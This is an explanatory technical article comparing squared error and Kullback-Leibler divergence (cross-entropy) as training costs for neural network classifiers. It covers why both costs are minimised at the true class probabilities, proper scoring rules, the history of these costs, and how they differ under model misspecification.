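# Squared error and Kullback-Leibler divergence as cost functions for training classifiers

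## What are the two costs, and what target should they reach?

Squared error and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence both measure how far a neural network's outputs are from the correct answers. Training lowers this measure, called the cost, over a collection of examples with known answers. The choice of cost matters most for classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Squared error is the older cost in this field. Cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a constant, is now standard. Both costs have their lowest average value when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes, so a network with unlimited flexibility, unlimited data and a perfect training procedure would learn the same outputs under either. Real networks have none of these advantages, so the two costs can lead to different outputs.

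### The problem

Suppose the input $x$ is a set of measurements from a patient who has exactly one of several conditions, and the class is that condition. Patients with identical measurements can have different conditions, so the class is random even for a fixed $x$. The posterior, $p(\text{class} \mid x)$, is the true probability of each class given the input. If 60 of every 100 patients with certain measurements have appendicitis, 30 have a kidney stone and 10 have an infection, the posterior for those measurements is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

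The Bayes classifier picks the class with the highest posterior. For these patients that is always "appendicitis", which is wrong 40% of the time. No other rule has a lower error rate. Always choosing "kidney stone" would be wrong 70% of the time, and always choosing "infection" 90%. The remaining errors occur because the measurements don't contain enough information to separate the cases.

A network computes one number for each class, the logit $z_j$, from the input and its parameters (the weights on its connections). A last step turns logits into numbers between 0 and 1. The sigmoid does this for each logit separately, $q_j = 1/(1+e^{-z_j})$. Softmax does it for all of them together:

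$$q_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

For the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, softmax gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which sums to one. Separate sigmoids give roughly (0.88, 0.67, 0.5), which sums to about 2. If the patient has exactly one of three conditions, the sigmoid outputs cannot be the probabilities of those conditions, though they may be sensible answers to three unrelated yes-or-no questions.

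The training data contain no posteriors. Each example carries one label, which the one-hot target encodes as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so a patient who turned out to have appendicitis has the target (1, 0, 0). Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes the slope of the average training cost with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

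$$w \leftarrow w - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial w}.$$

The training procedure then repeats these steps. In networks with hidden units, which lie between the input and output, backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards from the output layer. The average cost over the training set is only a stand-in for the population risk, the expected cost over the whole data distribution, which is what matters. Practitioners therefore keep a separate test set of examples not used in training to estimate how the network does on new inputs.

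### The two costs

Squared error is the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets, $\sum_j (q_j - t_j)^2$. When the outputs are probabilities, it is also called the Brier score. Many papers multiply it by one half, which halves every reported value but doesn't change where the minimum is.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions. For true probabilities $p$ and predicted probabilities $q$ it is the average log ratio between them,

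$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

with the average taken over $p$. It is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Older papers call it relative entropy. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

As it stands, nobody can compute the KL divergence from the posterior on real data, because nobody knows $p$. Cross-entropy gets round this. For a single example it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and computing it takes only the label. Now average it over the labels that can occur at one input. Class $j$ turns up with probability $p_j$ and then costs $-\log q_j$, so the average is

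$$-\sum_j p_j \log q_j \;=\; \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j} \;-\; \sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

The first term on the right is the KL divergence. The second is the entropy of the posterior, which measures how unpredictable the label is. This entropy does not contain $q$, so changing the weights cannot change it. Hinton made this point about the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of random network, in the survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures*. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) derives the same identity for modern deep networks, averaged over all inputs.

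If the posterior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the mean cross-entropy is 0.927, of which 0.898 is entropy and 0.029 is KL divergence. A network that output the exact posterior would still have a cross-entropy of 0.898. So if the cross-entropy levels off well above zero, the network may be poor or the problem may be noisy. On real data the entropy is unknown, so we can't tell which from the cross-entropy alone.

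### Two things called cross-entropy

The name covers two different formulas, which is a nuisance for anyone reading the older literature. The form now standard goes with softmax and is the one above: for a one-hot target, $-\log q_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. The older form treats every output as the answer to its own yes-or-no question and adds up one term for each:

$$-\sum_j \big[\,t_j \log q_j + (1-t_j)\log(1-q_j)\,\big].$$

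Treating each output as a separate probability suits the application in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks* (Baum and Wilczek, 1988), where each output stood for an illness that was present or absent, and a patient could have two. Softmax is a better fit when the classes exclude one another, because its outputs must sum to one. For two classes and a single sigmoid output, the formulas are the same.

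For the target (1, 0, 0) and outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Softmax cross-entropy is −log 0.7 = 0.357. The per-output form adds −log 0.8 and −log 0.9, for a total of 0.685.

| Outputs | Squared error | Softmax cross-entropy | Per-output cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.357 | 0.685 |
| (0.7, 0.29, 0.01) | 0.174 | 0.357 | 0.709 |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 1.941 | 4.605 | 8.527 |

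The top two rows differ only in how probability is split among the wrong classes. Softmax cross-entropy is the same in both, because for a single example it depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the other two costs are higher in the second row. The bottom row shows a confident mistake. Squared error there is close to 2, its maximum when the outputs are probabilities that sum to one. Both cross-entropies go to infinity as the probability of the correct class goes to zero.

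A cross-entropy from 1990 is often a different quantity from one calculated today, even for identical outputs. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, use "cross-entropy" only for the per-output formula and call the softmax version "normalized likelihood".

### Where they came from

Squared error came to neural networks from adaptive filters, devices that tune themselves to a signal. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, adjusted the weights of a simple linear unit to lower its mean squared error, and in the 1980s backpropagation extended the same cost to networks with hidden layers. Several proposals to use relative entropy then appeared close together. Hopfield (1987), in *Learning algorithms and probability distributions in feed-forward and feed-back networks*, replaced what he called an "arbitrary quadratic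 criterion" with the relative entropy between target and output probabilities, a measure already used for Boltzmann machines. Baum and Wilczek derived the per-output formula by seeking the weights that make the observed labels most probable. They also objected to the use of made-up targets such as 0.2 and 0.8, which people had adopted because training with squared error did not bring outputs fully to 0 or 1. Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, tried both costs on a small test problem and found relative entropy faster. Bridle (1990), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks…*, noted that nearly all of this work used separate outputs with independent yes-or-no targets. Bridle recommended softmax instead, and called softmax and the log of the correct output "natural partners".

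The case for relative entropy in those papers rested mostly on its interpretation. If the network picked its answers at random according to its softmax outputs, the weights that minimise softmax cross-entropy would be exactly those that make a fully correct set of training answers most probable. Squared error has a similar interpretation, which Hinton credits to Richard Golden. It is the maximum-likelihood cost if the targets have a Gaussian distribution around the outputs. That assumption about noise is false for class labels, but squared error still leads to the right probabilities, so the argument from interpretation is less decisive than it seems.

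### What counts as reaching the target

People say that a trained classifier is "optimal" and mean one of three things, which come apart easily.

In the strictest sense, reaching the target means that the network's outputs equal the posterior at every input. The network can do this only if its model family, the set of functions it can produce as its weights vary, contains the posterior. Such a family is called well-specified, and the weights that produce the posterior are its Bayes-optimal parameters.

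A family that does not contain the posterior is misspecified, and its "optimal parameters" can only be those with the lowest population risk. In Hinton's classic example, a network with two inputs, one output and no hidden units cannot output 1 when its inputs agree and 0 when they differ. Squared error and cross-entropy are both minimized by the posterior if the family contains it, but otherwise they may be minimized by different parameters.

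In the weakest sense, a network reaches the target if it makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier. This requires only that its largest output be for the class with the highest posterior probability. If the posterior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), outputs of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both lead to the right decision, but both are poor estimates of the probabilities. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal note that training with cross-entropy may produce good decisions before it produces accurate probabilities.

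A network can have a low error rate without agreeing exactly with the Bayes classifier, so error rate is a poor test of whether it has found the posterior. Hopfield simulated the diagnosis of appendicitis from eight noisy measurements. A perfect expert, who knew the posterior, was still wrong in 8.4% of cases. A network that learned from the expert's probabilities for just 20 patients disagreed with the expert on 1.4% of new cases, yet its error rate was also 8.4%. They disagreed mainly where the posterior was close to one half, and there either answer is wrong about equally often. Disagreements therefore grow in proportion to the network's distance from the ideal one, while excess errors grow only with the square of that distance.

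A classifier that makes the right decisions from inaccurate probabilities can start making wrong ones when conditions change. Richard and Lippmann describe how to adapt a classifier to new class frequencies by dividing each output by the class's share of the training data, multiplying by its new share, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people gives a patient a 0.6 probability of illness, and 0.6 is correct. In a population where one person in ten is ill, the corrected probability is 0.14, so the diagnosis changes to healthy. A network that output 0.98 would have made the same decision before the correction, but its corrected probability is 0.84, so it would still wrongly diagnose illness. Accurate probabilities also matter when some mistakes are worse than others, or when the system should pass doubtful cases to a person.

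### Why closeness is a matter of outputs

For a network with hidden units, we can't usefully measure how near the trained weights come to the optimal weights, because there is no single optimal setting. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not the function it computes. Richard and Lippmann's main network had one layer of 24 hidden units, which can be ordered in 24! (about 6 × 10²³) ways, so any optimal setting of that network has an enormous number of copies. Softmax adds another redundancy, because subtracting the same constant from every logit leaves the outputs unchanged (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Besides these equivalent solutions, Hinton reports that networks typically have a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions.

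Two networks can therefore have very different weights but compute the same function, and the average of two optimal settings is usually not optimal. It makes more sense to compare the outputs with the posterior. A convenient measure is the calibration error, defined here as the mean squared difference between predicted and true class probabilities. Models without hidden units are the exception, because their best setting is usually unique once a convention removes the softmax redundancy, which makes the distance between parameters meaningful.

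### Three sources of the remaining gap

Excess risk is the population risk of a model minus the lowest population risk that any model could have. Under cross-entropy that lowest value is the entropy term, so the excess risk is simply the mean KL divergence from the posterior to the outputs. Richard and Lippmann blame poor estimates on three things: a network of the wrong size, limited training data, and search procedures that do not find the optimum. Each has its own term in the excess risk. Let $R$ be the population risk and $R^*$ its lowest possible value. Let $\theta_F$ be the best setting that the family allows, $\theta_n$ the setting that minimises the cost on $n$ training examples (where one exists), and $\hat\theta$ the setting at which gradient descent actually stopped. Then

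$$R(\hat\theta)-R^* = \underbrace{R(\theta_F)-R^*}_{\text{limited model}} + \underbrace{R(\theta_n)-R(\theta_F)}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta_n)}_{\text{incomplete optimisation}} .$$

More data shrink the middle term but not the left one, which only a richer family can reduce. A richer family, though, usually takes more data to fit. The optimisation term can be negative, because the parameter setting that best fits the training set also fits its chance features. Stopping gradient descent before the training cost has converged, called early stopping, therefore sometimes leaves the network closer to the posterior than training to convergence would.

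## Why do both costs have their minimum at the true class probabilities?

The population risk is an average over inputs. If the model family is flexible enough, the output at one input doesn't restrict the output at any other, so we can minimize the risk one input at a time. We fix an input, average the cost over the labels that occur there, and find the output that minimizes this average.

### Ninety patients in a hundred

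Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, imagine 100 patients with the same symptom. Ninety have a certain disease and ten do not. The symptom is the network's only input, so its single output $q$ is the same for all of them. The target $t$ is 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy. The average squared error over the 100 patients is

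$$0.9\,(1-q)^2 + 0.1\,q^2, \qquad \text{with slope } \; 2\,(q-0.9),$$

and the average cross-entropy is

$$-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q), \qquad \text{with slope } \; \frac{q-0.9}{q\,(1-q)} .$$

Each slope is negative when $q$ is below 0.9, zero at 0.9 and positive above it. Each average therefore has a single minimum at 0.9, the share of patients who are ill. Replacing 0.9 with the posterior $p$ in the same two lines proves the result for any two-class problem.

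| Output | Average squared error | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.100 | infinite |

Both costs are lowest at the true class probabilities, but they can rank other outputs differently. If the true probability of a class is 0.9, an output of 0.99 has a lower expected squared error than 0.8 but a higher cross-entropy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that costs of this kind can rank imperfect predictions differently even with infinite data.

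Where the classes overlap, an output such as 0.9 can be exactly right, even though the network was trained only on zeros and ones. Richard and Lippmann found that many practitioners in 1991 took outputs away from 0 and 1 as a sign that the network needed more training or should make no decision.

With several classes, squared error has one term for each output. At a fixed input the target $t_j$ is 1 with probability $p_j$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of its term is

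$$p_j(1-q_j)^2 + (1-p_j)\,q_j^2 \;=\; (q_j-p_j)^2 + p_j(1-p_j).$$

The last part is the variance of the label and does not contain $q_j$. The rest is the squared distance from the posterior, which is zero only when $q_j = p_j$. For the posterior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the average squared error is 0.56, of which 0.54 is label variance and 0.02 is distance. The outputs sum to one at the minimum because the posteriors do, even if the network has separate sigmoids and no constraint on their sum.

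Softmax cross-entropy does need that constraint. Without it, raising every output would lower the cost. Written in terms of the logits, the average cost at one input is

$$-\sum_k p_k z_k + \log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

and its slope with respect to $z_j$ is $q_j - p_j$. All the slopes vanish when the outputs equal the posterior. This cost is convex in the logits, meaning that it curves upward or runs straight in every direction, so a point with zero slope is a global minimum. A posterior of exactly 0 or 1 is a slight exception, because finite logits can only approach it.

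The squared-error proof is older than the neural networks that made it popular. Richard and Lippmann trace the two-class case to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart and list seven papers from 1989 to 1991 that derived the result again or covered more than two classes.

### Which other costs have this minimum?

Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, worked out the general condition for costs that depend only on the size of the miss. Let $f(u)$ be the cost of missing the target by $u$. An output of $q$ misses by $1-q$ when the patient is ill and by $q$ when the patient is healthy, so the average cost is

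$$p\,f(1-q) + (1-p)\,f(q).$$

Its slope is zero when $f'(q)/f'(1-q) = p/(1-p)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. We want this to happen at $q=p$ for every possible posterior, and so we need

$$\frac{f'(q)}{f'(1-q)} = \frac{q}{1-q} \qquad \text{for all } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If $f$ also increases with the size of the miss, the point is a minimum. Hampshire and Pearlmutter call costs that meet these conditions "reasonable error measures".

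One family of solutions is

$$f'(u) = u^{r}(1-u)^{r-1}.$$

When we divide $f'(q)$ by $f'(1-q)$, the powers cancel to leave $q/(1-q)$. With $r=1$ we get $f'(u)=u$, so $f(u)=u^2/2$, which is half the squared error. With $r=0$ we get $f'(u)=1/(1-u)$, so $f(u)=-\log(1-u)$. The cost is then $-\log q$ for an ill patient and $-\log(1-q)$ for a healthy one, which is cross-entropy. Both costs therefore belong to one family, and every other value of $r$ gives another cost with the same minimum.

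We can rearrange the condition to see what the members have in common. It requires $f'(q)/q$ to equal $f'(1-q)/(1-q)$. If we write $\omega(q)$ for this shared value, the slope of the average cost becomes

$$\omega(q)\,(q-p).$$

The factor $q-p$ determines where the minimum is, and $\omega$ affects only how steeply the cost rises on either side. For half the squared error, $\omega$ is 1 everywhere. For cross-entropy, it is $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at an output of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99.

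Miller and colleagues reached a more general result, which does not assume that the cost depends only on the size of the miss. It also allows the target to be any number between 0 and 1. The question is then which costs have their minimum at the mean of the target, which for ordinary labels is the posterior. Their argument starts by writing the slope of the cost for one example as $(q-t)\,G(t,q)$, with $G$ unknown. Suppose the target takes two values, one below $q$ and one above, in proportions that make $q$ their mean. The average slope must be zero at that mean, and this is possible only if $G$ is the same for both values. The two values were arbitrary, so $G$ cannot depend on the target at all. The slope for a single example must therefore be

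$$(q-t)\,\omega(q), \qquad \omega(q)>0,$$

and any cost with such a slope has the right minimum. The condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The cost for healthy patients therefore determines the cost for ill patients, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Miller and colleagues also require the results to be the same whether 1 stands for illness or for health, which leads back to Hampshire and Pearlmutter's condition. A cost can have its minimum at the posterior without this symmetry. For example, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, plot the asymmetric cost with $\omega(q)=(1-q)^2$, which still has its minimum there.

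### Costs that miss the posterior

Squared error is the only power of the error that works. If the cost is $u^k$ with $k$ greater than 1, the minimum is at the output that satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(k-1)},$$

which equals the posterior for every $p$ only when $k=2$. For the group in which 90% are ill, the results are as follows.

| Power of the error | Output with the lowest average cost |
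|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.675 |
| 9 | 0.568 |

Powers above 2 push the output towards one half because they give large errors more weight. At an output of 0.9, the ten healthy patients add 0.066 to the average fourth-power cost, while the 90 ill patients add only 0.00009. Lowering the output reduces the first number by far more than it raises the second. Powers between 1 and 2 push the output away from one half, so it overstates certainty.

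For absolute error, the power of 1, the average cost here is $0.9-0.8q$, which is lowest at $q=1$. Buja and colleagues therefore count it as a cost for classification only. Minimizing it identifies the majority class, but gives the same $q$ whether 51% or 99% of the patients are ill. They add that support vector machines, a family of classifiers popular before deep learning, use a related cost and also don't estimate the probabilities.

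For powers above 1 the damage is milder. The output still rises with the posterior, so the largest output still belongs to the most probable class and the decisions are those of the Bayes classifier. Hampshire and Pearlmutter consider such costs defensible where the bias does no harm. With two classes we can even undo it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, use "reasonable" more broadly, for smooth costs that grow as the output moves away from the target. They adapt a 1982 result by Lindley on subjective probability. If $L_1'$ and $L_0'$ are the slopes of the cost for targets of 1 and 0, a zero average slope means that

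$$p = \frac{L_0'(q)}{L_0'(q)-L_1'(q)} .$$

For the fourth power this is $q^3/(q^3+(1-q)^3)$, which turns 0.675 back into 0.9. The correction depends only on the cost, so it requires no extra data. It is one-to-one as long as the right-hand side increases with $q$. For several classes, the same formula works if the cost is a sum with one term for each output. For other multiclass costs, Saerens and colleagues could derive only necessary conditions.

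Changing the targets also moves the minimum. If the target is $a$ for the ill and $b$ for the healthy, both squared error and per-output cross-entropy have their minimum at the mean target, $ap + b(1-p)$. With the targets 0.8 and 0.2 that Baum and Wilczek objected to, the best output for the 100 patients is 0.74. This is 0.16 below the true probability of illness, 0.9, which can be recovered as $(0.74-0.2)/0.6$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, every output converges to the same number and $p$ can't be recovered.

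The same rule about means applies when patients can have two conditions at once. Their targets can contain more than one 1, and Richard and Lippmann show that under squared error each output estimates the probability of the corresponding condition.

### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists had already faced this problem in judging forecasts. A forecaster might announce a 70% chance of rain while privately believing 90%, and a badly designed score could reward the false report. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that forecast verification had been controversial for over half a century. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and he arrived at squared error. In 1952, Good proposed the logarithmic score, and in 1956 McCarthy stated the general principle.

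A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. When a strictly proper rule is used as a training cost, the network's output replaces the report and the posterior replaces the belief, so the expected cost has its only minimum at the posterior. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of inputs and labels, only the true conditional probabilities minimise its expected value.

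Savage's 1971 description of these rules leads to a geometric proof, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version of it. For a fixed output $q$, the average cost is $p$ times the cost for an ill patient plus $1-p$ times the cost for a healthy one, which is a straight line when plotted against $p$. Let $H(p)$ be the average cost when the output equals the posterior. For squared error with one output, $H(p)=p(1-p)$, a curve that bends downward. The line for $q$ touches this curve at $p=q$ and lies above it everywhere else.

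At an output of 0.8, for example, the line has height 0.16 and slope −0.6. Where the posterior is 0.9, the line is at 0.10 and the curve at 0.09, which are the two squared errors in the first table. The ends of the line give the cost for a single patient, which is $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$ if the patient is ill and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if the patient is healthy. Any smooth curve that bends downward throughout gives a strictly proper cost if we draw its tangents this way, and the entropy curve gives cross-entropy. The gap between line and curve is the excess cost of a wrong output, which is $(q-p)^2$ for squared error and the KL divergence for cross-entropy.

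Buja and colleagues derive the shared minimum another way, from decisions. Suppose a doctor treats every patient for whom the classifier's output is above a threshold $c$. Treating a healthy patient has a cost of $c$, and failing to treat an ill one has a cost of $1-c$. The average cost is lowest when the doctor treats the patients whose posterior probability of illness exceeds $c$. Outputs equal to the posterior lead to the right decision at every threshold, so they also minimise any weighted sum of these decision costs. Essentially every proper scoring rule for two classes is such a sum, with weight $\omega(c)$ on threshold $c$. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and cross-entropy gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

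The class has many other members, including the spherical score, a reward equal to the probability given to the correct class divided by the length of the whole vector of probabilities. Boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, uses an exponential cost. Buja and colleagues show that on the probability scale this cost is the member of Hampshire and Pearlmutter's family with $r=-1/2$. As $r$ grows without limit, the family approaches the plain error rate, which is proper but not strictly proper because every output on the correct side of one half gives the same error rate.

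A natural-looking score can be improper. Gneiting and Raftery show that this is true of the linear score, which rewards forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened. With two classes, maximizing the linear score is the same as minimizing absolute error. They also report a 1979 result by Bernardo that, for probability densities and under some regularity conditions, the logarithm is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the density assigned to the observed outcome.

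### Two assumptions about noise

The early case for cross-entropy was based on maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the labels of the 100 patients are independent draws, each ill with the network's output probability $q$, the probability of 90 ill and 10 healthy patients in a given order is $q^{90}(1-q)^{10}$. The negative logarithm of this probability, divided by 100, is the average cross-entropy above.

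Squared error likewise follows from the likelihood when the noise is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The likelihood of a target $t$ is then proportional to $e^{-(t-q)^2/2\sigma^2}$, so its negative logarithm is $(t-q)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant.

With class labels, the error $t-q$ can take only two values at a given output, and its variance is not fixed. Where 90% of patients are ill and the output is 0.9, the error is 0.1 for the ill patients and −0.9 for the others. The variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for these patients and 0.25 where the classes are evenly mixed.

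Squared error has its minimum at the true class probability because the minimum depends only on the mean of the target. For any target $t$ with finite variance and any output $q$, the average of $(t-q)^2$ equals the variance of $t$ plus the squared distance from $q$ to the mean of $t$, so it is smallest when $q$ equals that mean. A normally distributed target and a 0-or-1 label therefore have the same best output if they have the same mean, and the mean of a 0-or-1 label is the probability of a 1. Saerens's *Non Mean Square Error Criteria for the Training of Learning Machines* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a cost to have its minimum at the conditional mean whatever the noise.

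The false assumption does affect how much each observation counts. Buja and colleagues show that every smooth proper scoring rule implies a variance for the label, equal to $1/\omega(q)$. For cross-entropy the implied variance is $q(1-q)$, which is correct for a yes-or-no label with probability $q$. For squared error it is constant, so an error of a given size influences the slope equally whether $q$ is near one half or near 0 or 1, where labels are very predictable. Buja and colleagues warn against giving this too much weight, because with individual yes-or-no labels they consider bias from a model of the wrong form the main danger.

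### What the proofs require

Hampshire and Pearlmutter state three conditions: unlimited independent training data, a network with enough capacity to represent the posterior, and classes whose distributions are not infinitely intricate. Their example of a distribution that fails the third condition is a fractal coastline, where some regions contain both land and sea at any scale of observation. The proofs also assume that training reaches the global minimum of the cost. Saerens and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and use "perfect training" to mean that a sufficiently powerful model has reached the minimum.

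The capacity condition is the easiest to meet in theory. Hampshire and Pearlmutter cite Cybenko's theorem that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

The data condition is much harder to satisfy than the example of the 100 patients suggests, because those patients all have the same input. With several continuous measurements, exact repeats hardly ever occur, so the average label at a training input is one patient's label. Under either cost, a network flexible enough to minimise the cost at each input separately would output 0 or 1 at every training point. The proofs need many examples in every region where the posterior is roughly constant. Hampshire and Pearlmutter note that if data are scarce, a network with ample capacity learns the inaccurate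 probabilities of its sample, and a smaller one may do better on new cases. Even 100 patients with the same input give only an estimate of the true probabilities, so Miller and colleagues define their probabilities as frequencies in the training set and leave sampling error aside.

The training sample must also contain the classes in their true proportions. Richard and Lippmann criticise the habit of training on extra examples of whatever the network most often confuses. If we kept all ten healthy patients but only ten of the ill ones, both costs would have their minimum at 0.5, and further training on that sample would not correct this.

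A shared minimum does not make the costs interchangeable, and Hampshire and Pearlmutter reject outright the idea that it does. As evidence they cite "classification figures of merit", which compare the output for the correct class with the largest other output and ignore the values of the posteriors. In theory, the smooth versions identify the right class only where its posterior is above one half, and elsewhere make all outputs equal. Yet networks trained with them had a median error rate of 1.5% when distinguishing the spoken sounds "b", "d" and "g". An earlier study by Hampshire and Waibel suggested that such measures might be more robust than ordinary costs when training data are scarce, though Hampshire and Pearlmutter concede that its findings were not broad enough to be conclusive.

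They propose instead to treat networks of the same design trained with different costs as different estimators of the ideal classifier. Statisticians compare estimators by their bias, the error that remains after averaging over many possible training sets, and their variance, the scatter from one training set to another. Two estimators can both be exact with infinite data and still differ in bias and variance with 100 examples. Waghmare and Ziegel made much the same point about proper scoring rules 35 years later. The 1990 paper recommends comparing the costs by bias and variance but does not do so.

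## What does each cost favour when the network cannot represent those probabilities?

When the network cannot represent the true probabilities, training cannot remove every error, and the two costs usually leave errors in different places. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the resulting parameters also differ in their robustness to bad data.

### Closest by which measure?

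At a single input, the average cost is a constant plus a distance from the posterior. Averaging over all inputs gives the population risk,

$$R(\theta) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,d\big(p(x),\,q_\theta(x)\big)\big],$$

where $d$ is the squared distance for squared error and the KL divergence for cross-entropy. A limited model with the lowest risk is therefore as close to the posterior as its family allows, measured by the cost's own distance. Miller and colleagues prove this for every cost that has its minimum at the mean of the target. They illustrate it with six training points at three different inputs. A parabola can pass through the average target at each input, but a straight line generally can't. The line that minimises squared error over the six points is also the line closest to the three averages. With a fourth-power cost it would not be.

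Cross-entropy favours the parameter setting with the lowest KL divergence from the true distribution, because minimising cross-entropy is maximum-likelihood estimation. If the observations are independent and only one setting has the lowest divergence, the estimate converges to that setting as the data grow, under some further conditions. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives a short derivation and refers to White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for those conditions.

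Misspecification does not always make the costs disagree. If a network can only give the same output at every input, both costs are lowest when that output is the overall frequency of the class. The difference appears when outputs vary with the input but share weights. Take the simplest such model, $q = \sigma(wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $w$ a single weight. Setting the slope of each average cost to zero gives

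$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,x\big]=0, \qquad \text{squared error:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,q(1-q)\,x\big]=0 .$$

The extra factor $q(1-q)$ under squared error is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Where the output is near 0 or 1, a gap between output and posterior therefore has little influence on the weight, even when the gap is large.

### Small errors and rare classes

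For two classes, the KL divergence has zero slope at $q=p$ and a second derivative there of $1/(p(1-p))$. A second-order expansion around that point gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{(q-p)^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)} .$$

For small errors, KL divergence is squared error with a weight that depends on the posterior. The weight is 2 when $p=0.5$ and about 50 when $p=0.01$, so the same small error counts about 25 times as much for the rare class. Buja and colleagues give the general form for any smooth proper scoring rule, $\tfrac12\omega(p)(q-p)^2$.

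The approximation is good only when the error is small compared with $p$ and $1-p$. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, so that $p=0.01$. An output of 0.001 corresponds to 10 cases and an output of 0.019 to 190. Both are off by 0.009, so they have the same squared error, 0.000081. The approximation gives both a KL divergence of 0.0041, but the exact values are 0.0141 for the low output and 0.0026 for the high one. KL divergence therefore penalises underestimating a rare class much more than overestimating it by the same amount.

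Squared error weights all decision thresholds $c$ equally, while cross-entropy, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains, spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds, $\log(c/(1-c))$. Cross-entropy therefore gives thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 as much weight as those from 0.24 to 0.76, whereas squared error gives the second range 58 times the weight of the first. Thresholds below 0.01 apply when missing a case is at least a hundred times worse than a false alarm.

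### Pinsker's inequality

A low KL divergence guarantees a low squared error. Pinsker's inequality puts this in terms of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(\sum_j |p_j-q_j|\Big)^2 .$$

With two classes, the right-hand side is $2(q-p)^2$, and the inequality follows from a formula of Buja and colleagues. The formula gives the excess cost of an output $q$ as the integral of $|p-c|\,\omega(c)$ over the thresholds $c$ between $p$ and $q$. For cross-entropy, $\omega(c)=1/(c(1-c))$, which is never below 4, so the integral is at least $4\cdot(q-p)^2/2 = 2(q-p)^2$.

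If a two-class network's cross-entropy is within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, its calibration error is at most 0.005, and its predicted probabilities are typically off by at most about 0.07. With more classes, the sum of the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities is still never larger than the KL divergence.

A small squared error does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If $p=0.01$ and the output falls from 0.01 towards zero, the squared difference never exceeds 0.0001, but the KL divergence grows without limit. A network can therefore have a very low squared error and still assign almost no probability to an event that happens once in a hundred cases.

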